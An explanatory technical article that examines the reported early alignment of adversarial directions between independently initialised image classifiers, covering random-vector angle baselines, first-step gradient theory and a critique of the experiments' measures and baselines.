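# Why adversarial directions of independently initialised networks can become correlated after the first few training steps

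## Adversarial directions and the angle between two untrained networks

An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Usually the model is an image classifier, which assigns the original photograph and the altered one to different classes even though a person sees no difference between them. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, even networks trained on different images. This carry-over between networks is called transfer.

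Transfer matters for security because attackers rarely have the model they want to fool. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing. Transfer lets an attacker use white-box methods in a black-box setting. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. In the setting of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker prepares the attack without querying the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured transfer over all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. Transfer rose when two detectors shared an underlying network design or training data, and the experiments did not support the idea that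 hiding such details makes a detector robust.

In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) reported that two networks with independent random starting weights began to share adversarial directions within the first few training steps, while both still classified at chance level. This does not fit the expectation that networks share weaknesses because they have learned similar things. How strange the result is depends on what the directions look like before any training, which theory describes fairly completely.

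### Terms and notation

The simplest network that shows the effect has two layers:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Hidden neuron j takes the dot product of x with its weight vector w_j, applies a fixed non-linear function σ, and adds the result, multiplied by a_j, to the output f(x). σ is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. For a network with two outputs, one per class, f is the difference between them.

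| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | input dimension; 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours) |
| w_j, a_j | first-layer weight vector and output weight of hidden neuron j |
| m | number of hidden neurons |
| y | label of an example, +1 or −1 |
| L | loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label |
| B | batch size |
| η | learning rate |

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of B labelled examples, computes the gradient of their average loss L with respect to the weights, and changes each weight w_j to w_j − η ∂L/∂w_j, where the learning rate η scales the change. This is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD); other optimisers rescale the gradient first. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 10,000 training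 images of cats and dogs, so an epoch over those two classes takes 79 steps at a batch size of 128.

An attacker differentiates the same loss with respect to the input and leaves the weights alone. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇_x L

and among all changes of a given length, the one parallel to ∇_x L raises the loss most. That is the adversarial direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a fast attack on this approximation, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so nearly linearly.

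The usual measure of transfer is the fooling rate, which Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define as the share of examples fooling the substitute that also fool the target. A more sensitive measure is the angle θ between the two networks' adversarial directions at the same image. In the linear approximation, a small step along the first network's direction raises the second network's loss by cos θ times as much as an equally long step along the second network's own direction. The first-order gain is therefore zero at 90°, and at larger angles the step lowers the second network's loss.

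BenShmuel reports folded angles, in which any angle a above 90° appears as 180° − a. Folding keeps the strength of a correlation but loses its sign, so a small folded angle alone does not show that a change harmful to one network also harms the other.

### The input gradient before training

By the chain rule, neuron j contributes a_j σ'(w_j·x) w_j to the gradient of f, where σ' is the slope of σ. Summing over neurons gives

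∇_x f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ'(w_j·x) w_j

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇_x f times a single number. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), this number is −y/(1 + exp(y f(x))), and its sign depends only on the label y. The sign is therefore the same for two networks given the same labelled image, so the angle between their adversarial directions equals the angle between their gradients ∇_x f.

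The adversarial direction is a weighted sum of the network's weight vectors. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for neurons whose w_j·x is positive and 0 for the rest, so the direction reduces to the sum of a_j w_j over the active neurons. Before training, the w_j are random vectors with no preferred direction and the a_j are random numbers with mean zero, so this sum should also be a random vector.

There is a catch in that last step, because σ'(w_j·x) depends on w_j, so the coefficients of the mixture are not independent of the vectors they multiply. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, deal with it by splitting each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The slope depends only on the part along x. For Gaussian weights the perpendicular part is independent of it, and so the mixture of perpendicular parts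 really is a Gaussian vector without preferred direction. Their result is

∇_x f(x) = α_∥ x + α_⊥ z

where z is a standard Gaussian vector confined to the directions perpendicular to x. With inputs of length √d, weight vectors of length about 1 and output weights of variance 1/m, α_∥ is of order 1/d and α_⊥ of order 1/√d. For a ReLU network the piece along x typically has 1/√d times the length of the random piece, or 1.8% at d = 3,072.

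A second network has independently drawn weights and therefore an independent z. The two gradients share only x, which makes up a fraction of order 1/√d of each, with a random sign. It therefore contributes a term of order 1/d to their cosine, about 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, which is far smaller than the chance overlap between their random components. The argument also holds for networks of different widths.

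Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, prove a related result about pairs of two-layer networks. They assume that the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it, and compare the components of the two networks' input gradients in those ℓ dimensions. When ℓ is a fixed fraction of d, the cosine between these components is at most of order 1/√ℓ with high probability. They also apply the result to trained networks, because training on such data hardly changes these components. Whatever makes the adversarial directions of two networks correlated must therefore act within the data subspace.

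BenShmuel's measurements agree with the theory at initialisation. In a pair of deep fully connected networks for telling CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, the average angle between their adversarial directions was close to 90° before training, and both networks had 50% accuracy.

### Untrained networks are already vulnerable

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a small step along the input gradient can change the predicted class of an untrained two-layer network. For an input of length √d, the network's output f(x) and the length of its input gradient are both of order 1. The gradient barely changes while the input moves by much less than √d, so the network is close to linear over that range. A single step of constant length along the gradient, in the direction that opposes the sign of f(x),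 is therefore enough to carry the output through zero and flip the class. The step's length relative to the input's is 1/√d, up to a constant.

In this setting "adversarial" means only that a small change reverses the prediction. An untrained network has no correct answers to lose.

The proof covers smooth activations and ReLU, for widths that grow more slowly than exponentially in d. Bubeck and colleagues also tested 100 random inputs on each of 100 random ReLU networks per architecture. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the classification of every input once both the dimension and the width exceeded 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but only at larger dimensions and widths. Montanari and Wu then removed the upper limit on width. Most recently, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial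 Perturbations* that one gradient step also suffices for convolutional networks with smooth activations, a constant number of layers and layers that do not widen too much. They also explain why an attacker essentially cannot do better than a perturbation of relative size 1/√d. Even for a linear classifier with random weights, an input x typically lies about ‖x‖/√d from the boundary between the classes.

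For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues remark, without writing out the proof, that the attacker can step along Σ_j a_j w_j instead of the gradient at x. This sum runs over all neurons, active or not, so its direction is the same for every input. The input-gradient formula makes the remark plausible. About half the neurons are active at any given x, so the gradient contains about half the terms of the full sum, and a short calculation puts the angle between the two vectors near 45°. The same reasoning gives an angle of about 60° between the gradients of one network at two perpendicular inputs, and a smaller angle at inputs that resemble each other. An untrained ReLU network thus has something close to a single adversarial direction, determined by its own random weights.

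An untrained network is therefore already vulnerable, because a tiny change along a certain direction flips its output. For two independently initialised networks, these directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude. A change made for the first network would therefore have to be √d times longer to have the same first-order effect on the second. It would then be about as long as the image itself, well outside the range where the linear approximation holds, and half the time it would push the second network's output the wrong way.

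### The angle between random vectors

Consider two independent vectors in d dimensions, each uniformly random in direction. Rotating the coordinates changes no angles, so we can treat the first vector as (1, 0, …, 0) and the second as a random vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each square has the same mean, so the mean squared cosine is exactly 1/d. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√d, the same order that the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives for the overlap of random directions.

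For d = 3,072 the root-mean-square cosine is 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of 88.97°. BenShmuel prints this angle as 88.96° and calls it the expected angle. However, the mean angle is 90°, since angles above and below 90° are equally likely, and the mean folded angle is 89.18°. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about early alignment, but 89.2° is the right baseline for an average of folded angles. That baseline moves towards 90° as the dimension grows.

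*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angle θ between two random vectors in d dimensions. The probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), and for large d it approaches a bell curve around 90° with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the standard deviation is 1.03°. BenShmuel checked this by simulating 100,000 pairs of random vectors of that dimension and found that the smallest angle was 85.29°. That is about 4.6 standard deviations from 90°, roughly where the most extreme of 100,000 draws from a bell curve should fall.

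BenShmuel found an angle near 70° between weight updates after a single step, and bounds the probability of such an angle arising by chance with Markov's inequality. The inequality uses only the mean of the squared cosine, and shows that the squared cosine exceeds t/d with probability at most 1/t. Setting t = 350 gives an angle of 70.27° and a bound of 0.0028, which would be noteworthy but not decisive if it were the actual probability. The bound is extremely loose, however, as BenShmuel partly acknowledges in noting that the real probabilities are lower. Integrating the exact density of Cai and colleagues gives a probability of about e^(−189), or 10^(−82), for a folded angle of 70.27° or less, so no feasible number of experiments would be likely to produce such an angle by chance.

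BenShmuel's angles between adversarial directions are means over more than 100 test images. The directions of one untrained ReLU network at different images resemble one another, so the individual angles are far from independent, and averaging them reduces chance variation less than it would for independent angles. A mean of 88.5° for a single pair of untrained networks would therefore be unremarkable, though a mean of 80° would be surprising.

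These odds apply to vectors with no preferred direction, which fairly describes freshly drawn weights. But vectors built from photographs vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the angle between two such vectors can be far from 90° without any learning.

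## What was measured in the first training steps

To find out when two networks begin to share adversarial directions, BenShmuel measured the angle between those directions after every training step instead of every epoch. Each experiment uses two independently initialised networks and a two-class task, usually the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. Both networks train on the same 10,000 images, but each in its own random order, so they see almost entirely different images in the early steps. After each step, BenShmuel computes both networks' adversarial directions at more than 100 test images and plots the average folded angle. A second plot shows each network's test accuracy. The optimiser is generally Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

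### From 90° to under 40° in one step

The most striking result comes from two deep fully connected networks trained with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times Adam's default, and a batch size of 128. After one step, the average angle between their adversarial directions fell from close to 90° to below 40°. Both networks still had 50% accuracy at that point. Accuracy began to improve at step 3 for one network and at step 10 for the other.

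An average angle of 40° means a strong correlation. If the angle were 40° at every test image, the cosine would be 0.77. The angle may vary between images, but the cosine of an angle θ between 0° and 90° is never less than 1 − θ/90°, so an average folded angle below 40° implies an average absolute cosine above 0.55. The corresponding average for random vectors in 3,072 dimensions is 0.014. In the linear approximation, a small step along one network's adversarial direction therefore changes the other network's loss, on average, by more than half as much as the most effective step of the same length.

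Each network had seen only 128 images, or 1.3% of the training set. BenShmuel points out that 128 is also far below the input dimension of 3,072, so each network could fit its batch in many different ways. However, photographs do not vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions, which weakens this comparison.

The images that both networks see cannot explain the drop. Two random batches of B images from a set of N share B²/N images on average. Here that is 1.6 images, and about one pair of batches in five shares none. If images were independent random vectors, two batches could resemble each other only through the images they share, and the expected cosine between their sums would equal the shared fraction. That fraction is 1.3% here, which corresponds to an angle of 89.3°.

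The overlap between the two networks' training images grows during training. By step 10 each network has trained on 1,280 images, and about 164 of these (13%) are the same for both. The first step is therefore the clearest evidence that two networks can align without training on the same images.

### Other networks and settings

BenShmuel reports the same effect in convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image instead of connecting every pixel to every neuron. One pair of networks was trained on CIFAR-10. Another experiment used VGG11, a standard convolutional design, to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs. Eight further cases, all using images of cats and dogs, include fully connected networks of two depths and ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers.

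The table below gives the settings. The last column is the expected number of images that appear in both networks' first batches (B²/N). Architecture A has four convolutional layers. Architecture B has seven, each followed by batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch.

| Run | Network 1 | Network 2 | Learning rate | Batch size | Images in common |
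|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | Deep fully connected | Deep fully connected | 0.01 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Convolutional run | Architecture B | Architecture B | 0.001 | 128 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet run | VGG11 | VGG11 | 0.001 | 16 | under 1 |
| Case 1 | Deep fully connected | Deep fully connected | 0.001 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Case 2 | Deep fully connected | Deep fully connected | 0.0001 | 1,024 | 105 |
| Case 3 | Shallow fully connected | Shallow fully connected | 0.01 | 128 | 1.6 |
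| Case 4 | Shallow fully connected | Deep fully connected | 0.01 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Case 5 | Shallow fully connected | Deep fully connected | 0.001 | 1,024 | 105 |
| Case 6 | Architecture A | Architecture A | 0.001 | 1,024 | 105 |
| Case 7 | Architecture B | Architecture A | 0.001 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Case 8 | ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 0.001 | 16 | 0.03 |

The paper gives numerical values for the angles only in the main run and shows the others only as curves. It presents the additional runs as cases that "clearly show" the effect, so they illustrate it but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs across reasonable settings.

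These runs isolate architecture better than any other factor. The main run, Case 3 and Case 4 use the same learning rate and batch size and differ only in whether the networks are deep or shallow. Cases 4, 5 and 7 each pair two different architectures, so early alignment does not require the networks to have the same architecture.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge. The main run and Case 1 differ only in learning rate, so comparing their curves isolates its effect for one architecture. The paper's longer runs, which follow training over epochs, also vary only the learning rate. But from Case 1 to Case 2, and again from Case 4 to Case 5, the learning rate falls tenfold while the batch size rises eightfold, and no two runs differ only in batch size. The lower learning rate and larger batch could partly offset each other, because the first makes each step smaller and the second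 makes its direction less noisy.

At a batch size of 1,024, overlap between the batches also becomes a possible cause of correlation. With independent shuffles, the first batches in Cases 2, 5 and 6 have about 105 images (10%) in common. By the same reasoning as before, this could produce a cosine of about 0.1 between the two batch sums, an angle of 84°. A modest departure from 90° in these three cases would therefore be weaker evidence than the same departure in the main run. However, BenShmuel describes the batches as disjoint. If the training program enforced this, rather than just shuffling the images twice, there was no overlap.

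According to BenShmuel, the effect is strongest when the two networks have similar, though not necessarily identical, hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size. The listed cases do not test this, because both networks in each case use the same learning rate and batch size, and only their architectures sometimes differ.

The paper also reports early alignment with RMSprop, an optimiser related to Adam, and a weaker effect with SGD, with or without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). It does not identify any of the plotted runs as using these optimisers. The measurements behind its proposed explanation come from single SGD steps with batches of 30, not from the experiments that produced the main result.

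Convolutional networks also need a different baseline. Because they reuse the same filter weights across the image, the entries of their input gradients are not independent, and chance angles can spread more widely around 90° than the formula for random vectors predicts. The mean is still 90° because, in an untrained network, any set of final-layer weights is as likely as its negative, and negating the weights reverses ∇_x f. The best baseline for each curve is therefore its value before training. BenShmuel reports that the directions were close to perpendicular at that point.

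### What the folded angle leaves out

BenShmuel folded the angles because some correlations were negative, but does not state which runs or how many images had negative correlations. On those images, a change that worsens one network's output improves the other's.

How much the folding hides depends on whether it was done before or after averaging. Suppose the angle is 40° at 50 test images and 140° at another 50. Folding each angle and then averaging gives 40°, which looks like strong transfer, while averaging first gives 90°, which looks like none. The paper describes folding "each angle", which suggests the first procedure. If so, the main result is compatible with changes that transfer at some images and have the opposite effect at others. If BenShmuel instead folded only the averages, an average below 40° would mean that most images agreed in sign. A plot of the raw cosines would show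 whether the signs agree, without any new training.

The paper also does not name the method that computed the adversarial directions, and the choice affects the angles. For example, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which discards some of the agreement between two networks. If the corresponding entries of the two gradients follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, the cosine between their sign vectors is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Two gradients 40° apart then give sign vectors 56° apart. If the measured 40° is instead an angle between sign vectors, the gradients were only about 21° apart. The alignment is strong in either case, but comparing the measured angle with a theoretical angle between gradients requires knowing the method.

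### From angles to successful attacks

Research on transfer usually counts successful attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the attack success rate, which, unlike the fooling rate, counts all adversarial examples, including those that fail on the substitute. In their benchmark of trained networks, they computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with an iterated version of the fast attack. These examples fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, a VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time.

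BenShmuel reports no success rate, and the angle alone does not determine one. In the linear approximation, a step of length ε along the first network's adversarial direction moves the second network's output f₂ towards the wrong class by

ε cos θ ‖∇_x f₂‖

For an image that the second network classifies correctly, the prediction flips only if this exceeds |f₂(x)|. Success therefore depends on the angle, on how steeply the second network's output changes, and on how far that output is from zero, all of which can change in one training step.

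The standard success rate would also be hard to interpret at this stage. Networks with 50% accuracy misclassify half of the unaltered test images, so even an attack with no effect would have a success rate of about 50%. Measuring how often the first network's adversarial changes flip the second network's predictions, compared with random changes of the same length, would be more informative.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) concludes that gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, accurately measures transfer between trained classifiers. In pairs of models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, the adversarial changes computed against the two models were more similar when this cosine was larger. BenShmuel made no such comparison for networks a few steps into training.

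### Accuracy and unlearnable data

BenShmuel concludes from the flat accuracy curves that early alignment has no relation to a network's ability to learn and generalise. Accuracy is too coarse a measure to support this, because it depends only on the sign of the output f(x). Suppose that after one step a network outputs 3.1 for every cat and 2.9 for every dog. All the outputs are positive, so the network puts every image in the same class and scores 50% on the test set, which contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. Yet its outputs already separate the two classes, and moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would raise its accuracy to 100%.

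Real outputs would not separate so cleanly, but a large first step can easily push all of them to one side of zero. A check for this could use a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the probability that a random cat receives a higher output than a random dog. This probability is 50% for a network with no information about the classes. Without such a measure, the main run shows that alignment came before any gain in accuracy, but not that it came before the networks had learned anything about cats and dogs.

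In Architecture B and ResNet18, batch normalisation can keep test accuracy at chance in the first steps, whatever the weights have learned. During training, these networks normalise with the statistics of the current batch. At test time, common software instead uses a running average, which after one step still consists mostly of its starting values. The main run does not have this problem if its fully connected networks have no batch normalisation.

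BenShmuel also suggests that early alignment might occur even where there is nothing to learn, either because the classes do not differ in meaning or because the images are random noise. The listed runs all use pairs of real categories, so none of them tests this. The two suggestions need separate experiments. Assigning random labels to photographs would remove the difference between the classes but keep what photographs have in common, such as smooth areas and similar average colours. Replacing the photographs with noise would remove most of that structure as well. Alignment in the first experiment but not in the second would suggest that image statistics cause it.

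### Repetition and replication

The paper presents one pair of networks per setting and reports no repeated runs or error bars. This hardly weakens the evidence for early alignment, at least in fully connected networks, because chance cannot plausibly explain an angle below 40°. But it leaves the typical size of the effect unknown. The two networks in the main run had the same architecture and settings, yet one began to improve seven steps before the other, so the random weights and the order of the images clearly affect these first steps.

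The angles for a single pair of networks are not independent, so averaging over 100 test images does not replace repeated runs. Repeating the experiment with many pairs would take little compute, because the main result needs only one training step per network. BenShmuel ran the experiments on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014.

No replication or direct follow-up appears to have come out by December 2026. The nearest later work, *Going Further* (2023), examines why attacks transfer better when the attacker stops training the substitute early, but it does not repeat the measurement of angles after the first steps. It disputes the common explanation that networks first learn robust features, which many models share, and only later learn brittle ones. Instead, it looks for an explanation in flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly.

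## Why the neurons of one network receive similar updates

Two networks can come to share an adversarial direction only if training changes their weights in similar ways. BenShmuel found this similarity even within the first layer of a single network. After one training step, the update vectors of different hidden neurons are clearly correlated, although the neurons started from unrelated weights. The paper reports this as an experimental finding and does not derive it. The derivation takes only a few lines and also predicts how far from parallel the update vectors should be.

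### The gradient of the first layer

Take the two-layer network f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x) with the logistic loss. For one labelled image, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w_j = −[y / (1 + exp(y f(x)))] · a_j σ'(w_j·x) · x

The factor in square brackets comes from the loss and is the same for all neurons. The factor a_j σ'(w_j·x) measures how strongly the output responds to neuron j. Both are numbers, so a single image changes every weight vector by a multiple of that image. The neurons' updates differ only because each neuron weights the images in a batch differently.

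Before training, f(x) is close to zero and the bracket is close to y/2. The approximation is forgiving: for outputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the bracket has a size between 0.38 and 0.62. Averaging over a batch of B images gives the update vector for one step of SGD:

Δw_j = (η a_j / 2B) Σ_i y_i σ'(w_j·x_i) x_i

BenShmuel's networks have two outputs and use the negative log-likelihood loss. The same formula applies to a two-output network with one hidden layer if a_j is the difference between neuron j's two output weights.

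Inside the sum, only the slope σ'(w_j·x_i) depends on the neuron. Let c be the average slope over random weights, and let g_ij be the amount by which neuron j's slope at image i departs from it. The update vector then splits into two parts:

Δw_j = (η a_j / 2) (c β̂ + r_j)

β̂ = (1/B) Σ_i y_i x_i

r_j = (1/B) Σ_i y_i g_ij x_i

The update vector of neuron j is a multiple of the label-weighted input average β̂ plus a remainder r_j specific to that neuron. All neurons share the direction β̂ because it depends on the images and their labels but not on the network's weights. Stacking the update vectors of all m neurons as the rows of a matrix gives a rank-one matrix, whose rows are multiples of β̂, plus a matrix of remainders.

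With a linear activation, the slope is constant, so every r_j is zero and all update vectors are exactly parallel. With ReLU, the slope is 1 or 0, so c is 1/2 and g_ij is either 1/2 or −1/2.

A neuron moves along β̂ if its output weight a_j is positive and against it if a_j is negative, so about half of all pairs of update vectors should have an angle above 90°. The output weights fully account for these opposite signs, so folding the angles is harmless for this measurement, though not for adversarial directions.

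### The rank-one theorem

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the shared part dominates the first gradient in a particular sense. Let G be the matrix of update vectors before multiplication by the learning rate, and let A be its rank-one part, which is proportional to a β̂ᵀ. Then, with probability at least 1 − B exp(−k log² B),

‖G − A‖ ≤ C (log² B / √B) ‖G‖

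where k and C are constants and ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The relative error thus shrinks roughly as 1/√B.

The theorem holds under these assumptions:

- The batch size, the input dimension and the number of hidden neurons all grow in proportion to one another.
- The inputs are Gaussian vectors with independent entries, and the labels are a smooth enough function of the input plus noise.
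- The activation has bounded first, second and third derivatives, and its average value for a standard Gaussian input z is zero.
- The average of zσ(z) is not zero. This average equals the mean slope c, so the condition guarantees that a shared term exists. It fails for σ(z) = z² − 1, whose positive and negative slopes cancel.
- The weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that the initial output is close to zero.
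- The loss is the squared error. At zero output, its gradient has the factor y where the logistic loss has y/2, which changes only the length of the step.

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) later state the result more compactly in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, writing the gradient as c a β̂ᵀ plus an error. The rank-one term keeps a fixed size as the network grows, while the error shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. They note that ReLU meets their conditions on the activation once we subtract the constant 1/√(2π) from it. This doesn't change the slopes, so ordinary ReLU has the same gates and the same split into β̂ and remainders.

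*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) gives the same approximation, with the same rate, for the correlation loss, which rewards outputs that correlate with the labels. The labels there depend on several hidden directions in the input, but the first step picks up only one direction, β̂. Moniri and Hassani use polynomial activations to keep the formulas simple and say that similar results hold more widely.

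The experiments on early alignment are far from the limit that the theorem describes. The factor log² B/√B is about 2.1 at batch sizes of both 30 and 128. Even if C were 1, the bound would therefore allow an error twice as large as the gradient, and it would fall below the size of the gradient only for batches of more than about 5,500 images. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this at these batch sizes. Photographs also violate the assumption of independent Gaussian entries. Ba and colleagues expect that nearly perpendicular inputs would suffice, but photographs do not satisfy this weaker condition either.

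### Nearly rank-one does not mean nearly parallel

A matrix can be close to rank-one in operator norm while its rows point in quite different directions. A matrix with m rows of length 1 has operator norm √m if the rows are all parallel, but only 1 if they are all perpendicular. The operator norm therefore depends mostly on what the rows have in common. In the gradient, every remainder r_j can be as long as the shared part cβ̂, and the matrix of remainders will still have a small operator norm if the remainders point in many different directions.

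Neurons with ReLU activations receive similar updates. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so each image contributes to a neuron's update vector either fully or not at all. Suppose the images are equally long and perpendicular to one another, as independent random vectors in 3,072 dimensions nearly are. In a batch of B images, about half contribute to any given neuron's update, and about a quarter contribute to the updates of both neurons in a pair. Leaving out common factors, the dot product of the two update vectors is B/4 and the squared length of each is B/2. The cosine is therefore 1/2 in absolute value, which is a folded angle of 60°.

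Splitting each update vector into cβ̂ and a remainder r_j gives the same number. With half-open gates, the two parts have the same length and are perpendicular on average, so each update vector lies 45° from the line through β̂. The remainders of two neurons are unrelated, so the cosine between their update vectors is cos² 45°, or 1/2.

The batch size cancels out of this calculation. In a batch of 30, the number of images that open both gates varies by chance, which spreads the individual angles by 7° or 8°, but their mean stays at 60°.

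For other activations, the cosine is the square of the mean slope divided by the mean squared slope. Smooth activations give a higher cosine than ReLU because their slopes vary less. For tanh, the cosine is 0.79 and the angle is 38° when w_j·x has variance 1.

### The measured angles

BenShmuel measured the angles after one SGD step on images of cats and dogs, with a batch size of 30. The experiment used a shallow and a deep fully connected architecture, and the two networks in each pair trained on different batches. The values are mean folded angles. The single-network columns average over pairs of neurons within that network, and the last column averages over pairs with one neuron from each network.

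| Architectures | Within network 1 | Within network 2 | Between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow and shallow | 72.83° | 74.22° | 73.74° |
| Deep and deep | 75.40° | 75.29° | 75.92° |
| Deep and shallow | 73.45° | 74.37° | 74.02° |

These angles correspond to cosines between 0.24 and 0.30. The update vectors are therefore correlated, but only about half as strongly as in the simplest model, where half-open gates give a cosine of 1/2.

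BenShmuel compares all nine values with the 88.96° for random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, but this baseline is too high for the angles within a network. Every update vector in the first layer is a weighted sum of the same 30 images, so all of them lie in a space of at most 30 dimensions. Random vectors in 30 dimensions have a mean folded angle of about 81.5°. The measured angles are 6° to 9° below this baseline, compared with 14° to 16° below BenShmuel's. The baseline is lower still because photographs resemble one another. Some of the correlation within a network would therefore appear even if each neuron weighted the images at random.

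The last column does not have this problem, because the two networks trained on different images. In each row, the angle between the networks exceeds the average angle within them by at most 0.6°. So two neurons in different networks, with different batches, receive update vectors almost as similar as those of two neurons in the same network.

The model with perpendicular images predicts angles of 60° within a network and close to 90° between networks whose batches share no images, which is quite different from the measurements. The measured similarity must therefore come mainly from something that different batches of cat and dog photographs have in common, rather than from neurons processing the same images.

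The differences between architectures are too small to interpret. The two shallow networks in the first row differ by 1.4°, nearly as much as the shallow row differs from the deep one. If the last row lists the networks in the order of its label, the deep network has the smaller angle, which reverses the pattern of the other two rows. Each row also comes from a single run.

The gap between the predicted 60° and the measured 73° to 75° still needs explaining. The prediction assumes that the images are unrelated, which is not true of photographs, and that the network has a single hidden layer, which is not true of deeper networks.

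### Images with a common mean

Pixel values are usually stored as numbers from 0 to 1, so two photographs share a large component, the mean image, which is roughly a uniform grey. In CIFAR-10, pixel values have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, which makes the cosine between two typical images about 0.78. The cosine between unrelated random vectors would be near zero.

The input to neuron j is the dot product of w_j with the mean image plus a smaller part that varies from image to image. When the first term is large in magnitude, its sign determines whether the gate is open or closed for nearly every image. For Gaussian weights, a given gate is in the same state for two images at an angle θ with probability 1 − θ/180°. This probability is 50% for perpendicular images and about 78% for typical CIFAR-10 images with uncentred pixels. If we treat the variation around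 the mean image as unstructured, about half of the gates are open for more than 90% of the images or for fewer than 10%.

Let p_j be the fraction of images for which neuron j's gate is open. In the directions perpendicular to the mean image, the cosine between the neuron's update vector and β̂ is then about √p_j in absolute value, and the squared length of the update vector is proportional to p_j and a_j²:

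| Gate open for | Angle to β̂ (folded) | Relative squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of images | 18° | 9 |
| 50% of images | 45° | 5 |
| 10% of images | 72° | 1 |

Neurons that are on for most of the batch receive large updates that lie close to the line through β̂, while neurons that are off for most of it receive small updates that depend on only a few images. A neuron that is off for the whole batch receives no update. Most of the change to the first layer therefore comes from updates that are closer to parallel than they would be if each neuron were on for half the batch.

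Neuron j moves along the mean image in proportion to the difference between the number of cat images and the number of dog images that open its gate. The size and sign of this movement vary between neurons, but all of them move along the same line, which reduces the folded angles further.

A plain average of angles can hide this because it gives short and long update vectors equal weight. Suppose half of the neurons are on for 90% of the images and half for 10%. The angle between the components of two neurons' updates perpendicular to the mean image is 26° if both neurons are mostly on, 73° for a mixed pair, and 84° if both are mostly off. The average is 64°, slightly more than the 60° for half-open gates, although the mostly-on neurons account for nine tenths of the squared length of the update. Weighting each pair by the lengths of its update vectors would better describe how the layer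 as a whole moves.

Many training programs first subtract the average pixel value from each image, but BenShmuel does not say whether these experiments did. Subtraction removes the average grey the images share but not their differences in brightness. Bright images still tend to open the same gates, which dark images tend to close.

### Deeper networks

In a network with more hidden layers, a first-layer neuron influences the output through all the later layers. The constant a_j gives way to a backpropagated signal b_j(x), the derivative of the output with respect to the activity of neuron j. The update vector becomes

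Δw_j = (η / 2B) Σ_i y_i b_j(x_i) σ'(w_j·x_i) x_i

If b_j(x) were the same for all images, it would only set the length and sign of the update vector, as a_j does in the two-layer network. In general, b_j(x) depends on the image, because the image determines the slopes in the later layers. The average of b_j(x) over images multiplies β̂, and its variation across images adds to the remainder r_j.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, identify conditions under which the shared part dominates for individual neurons. In their analysis, each step of the first layer is approximately

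Δw_j ≈ η ā_j [σ'(0) β̂ + σ''(0) Ĉ w_j]

Ĉ = (1/B) Σ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ

Here ā_j, the effective readout, is the backpropagated signal that neuron j would receive if every later layer were linear. It depends on the initial weights but not on the image. Dandi and colleagues call the first term the "linear spike". Later layers have a term of the same form, with the activities of the layer below in place of the image x.

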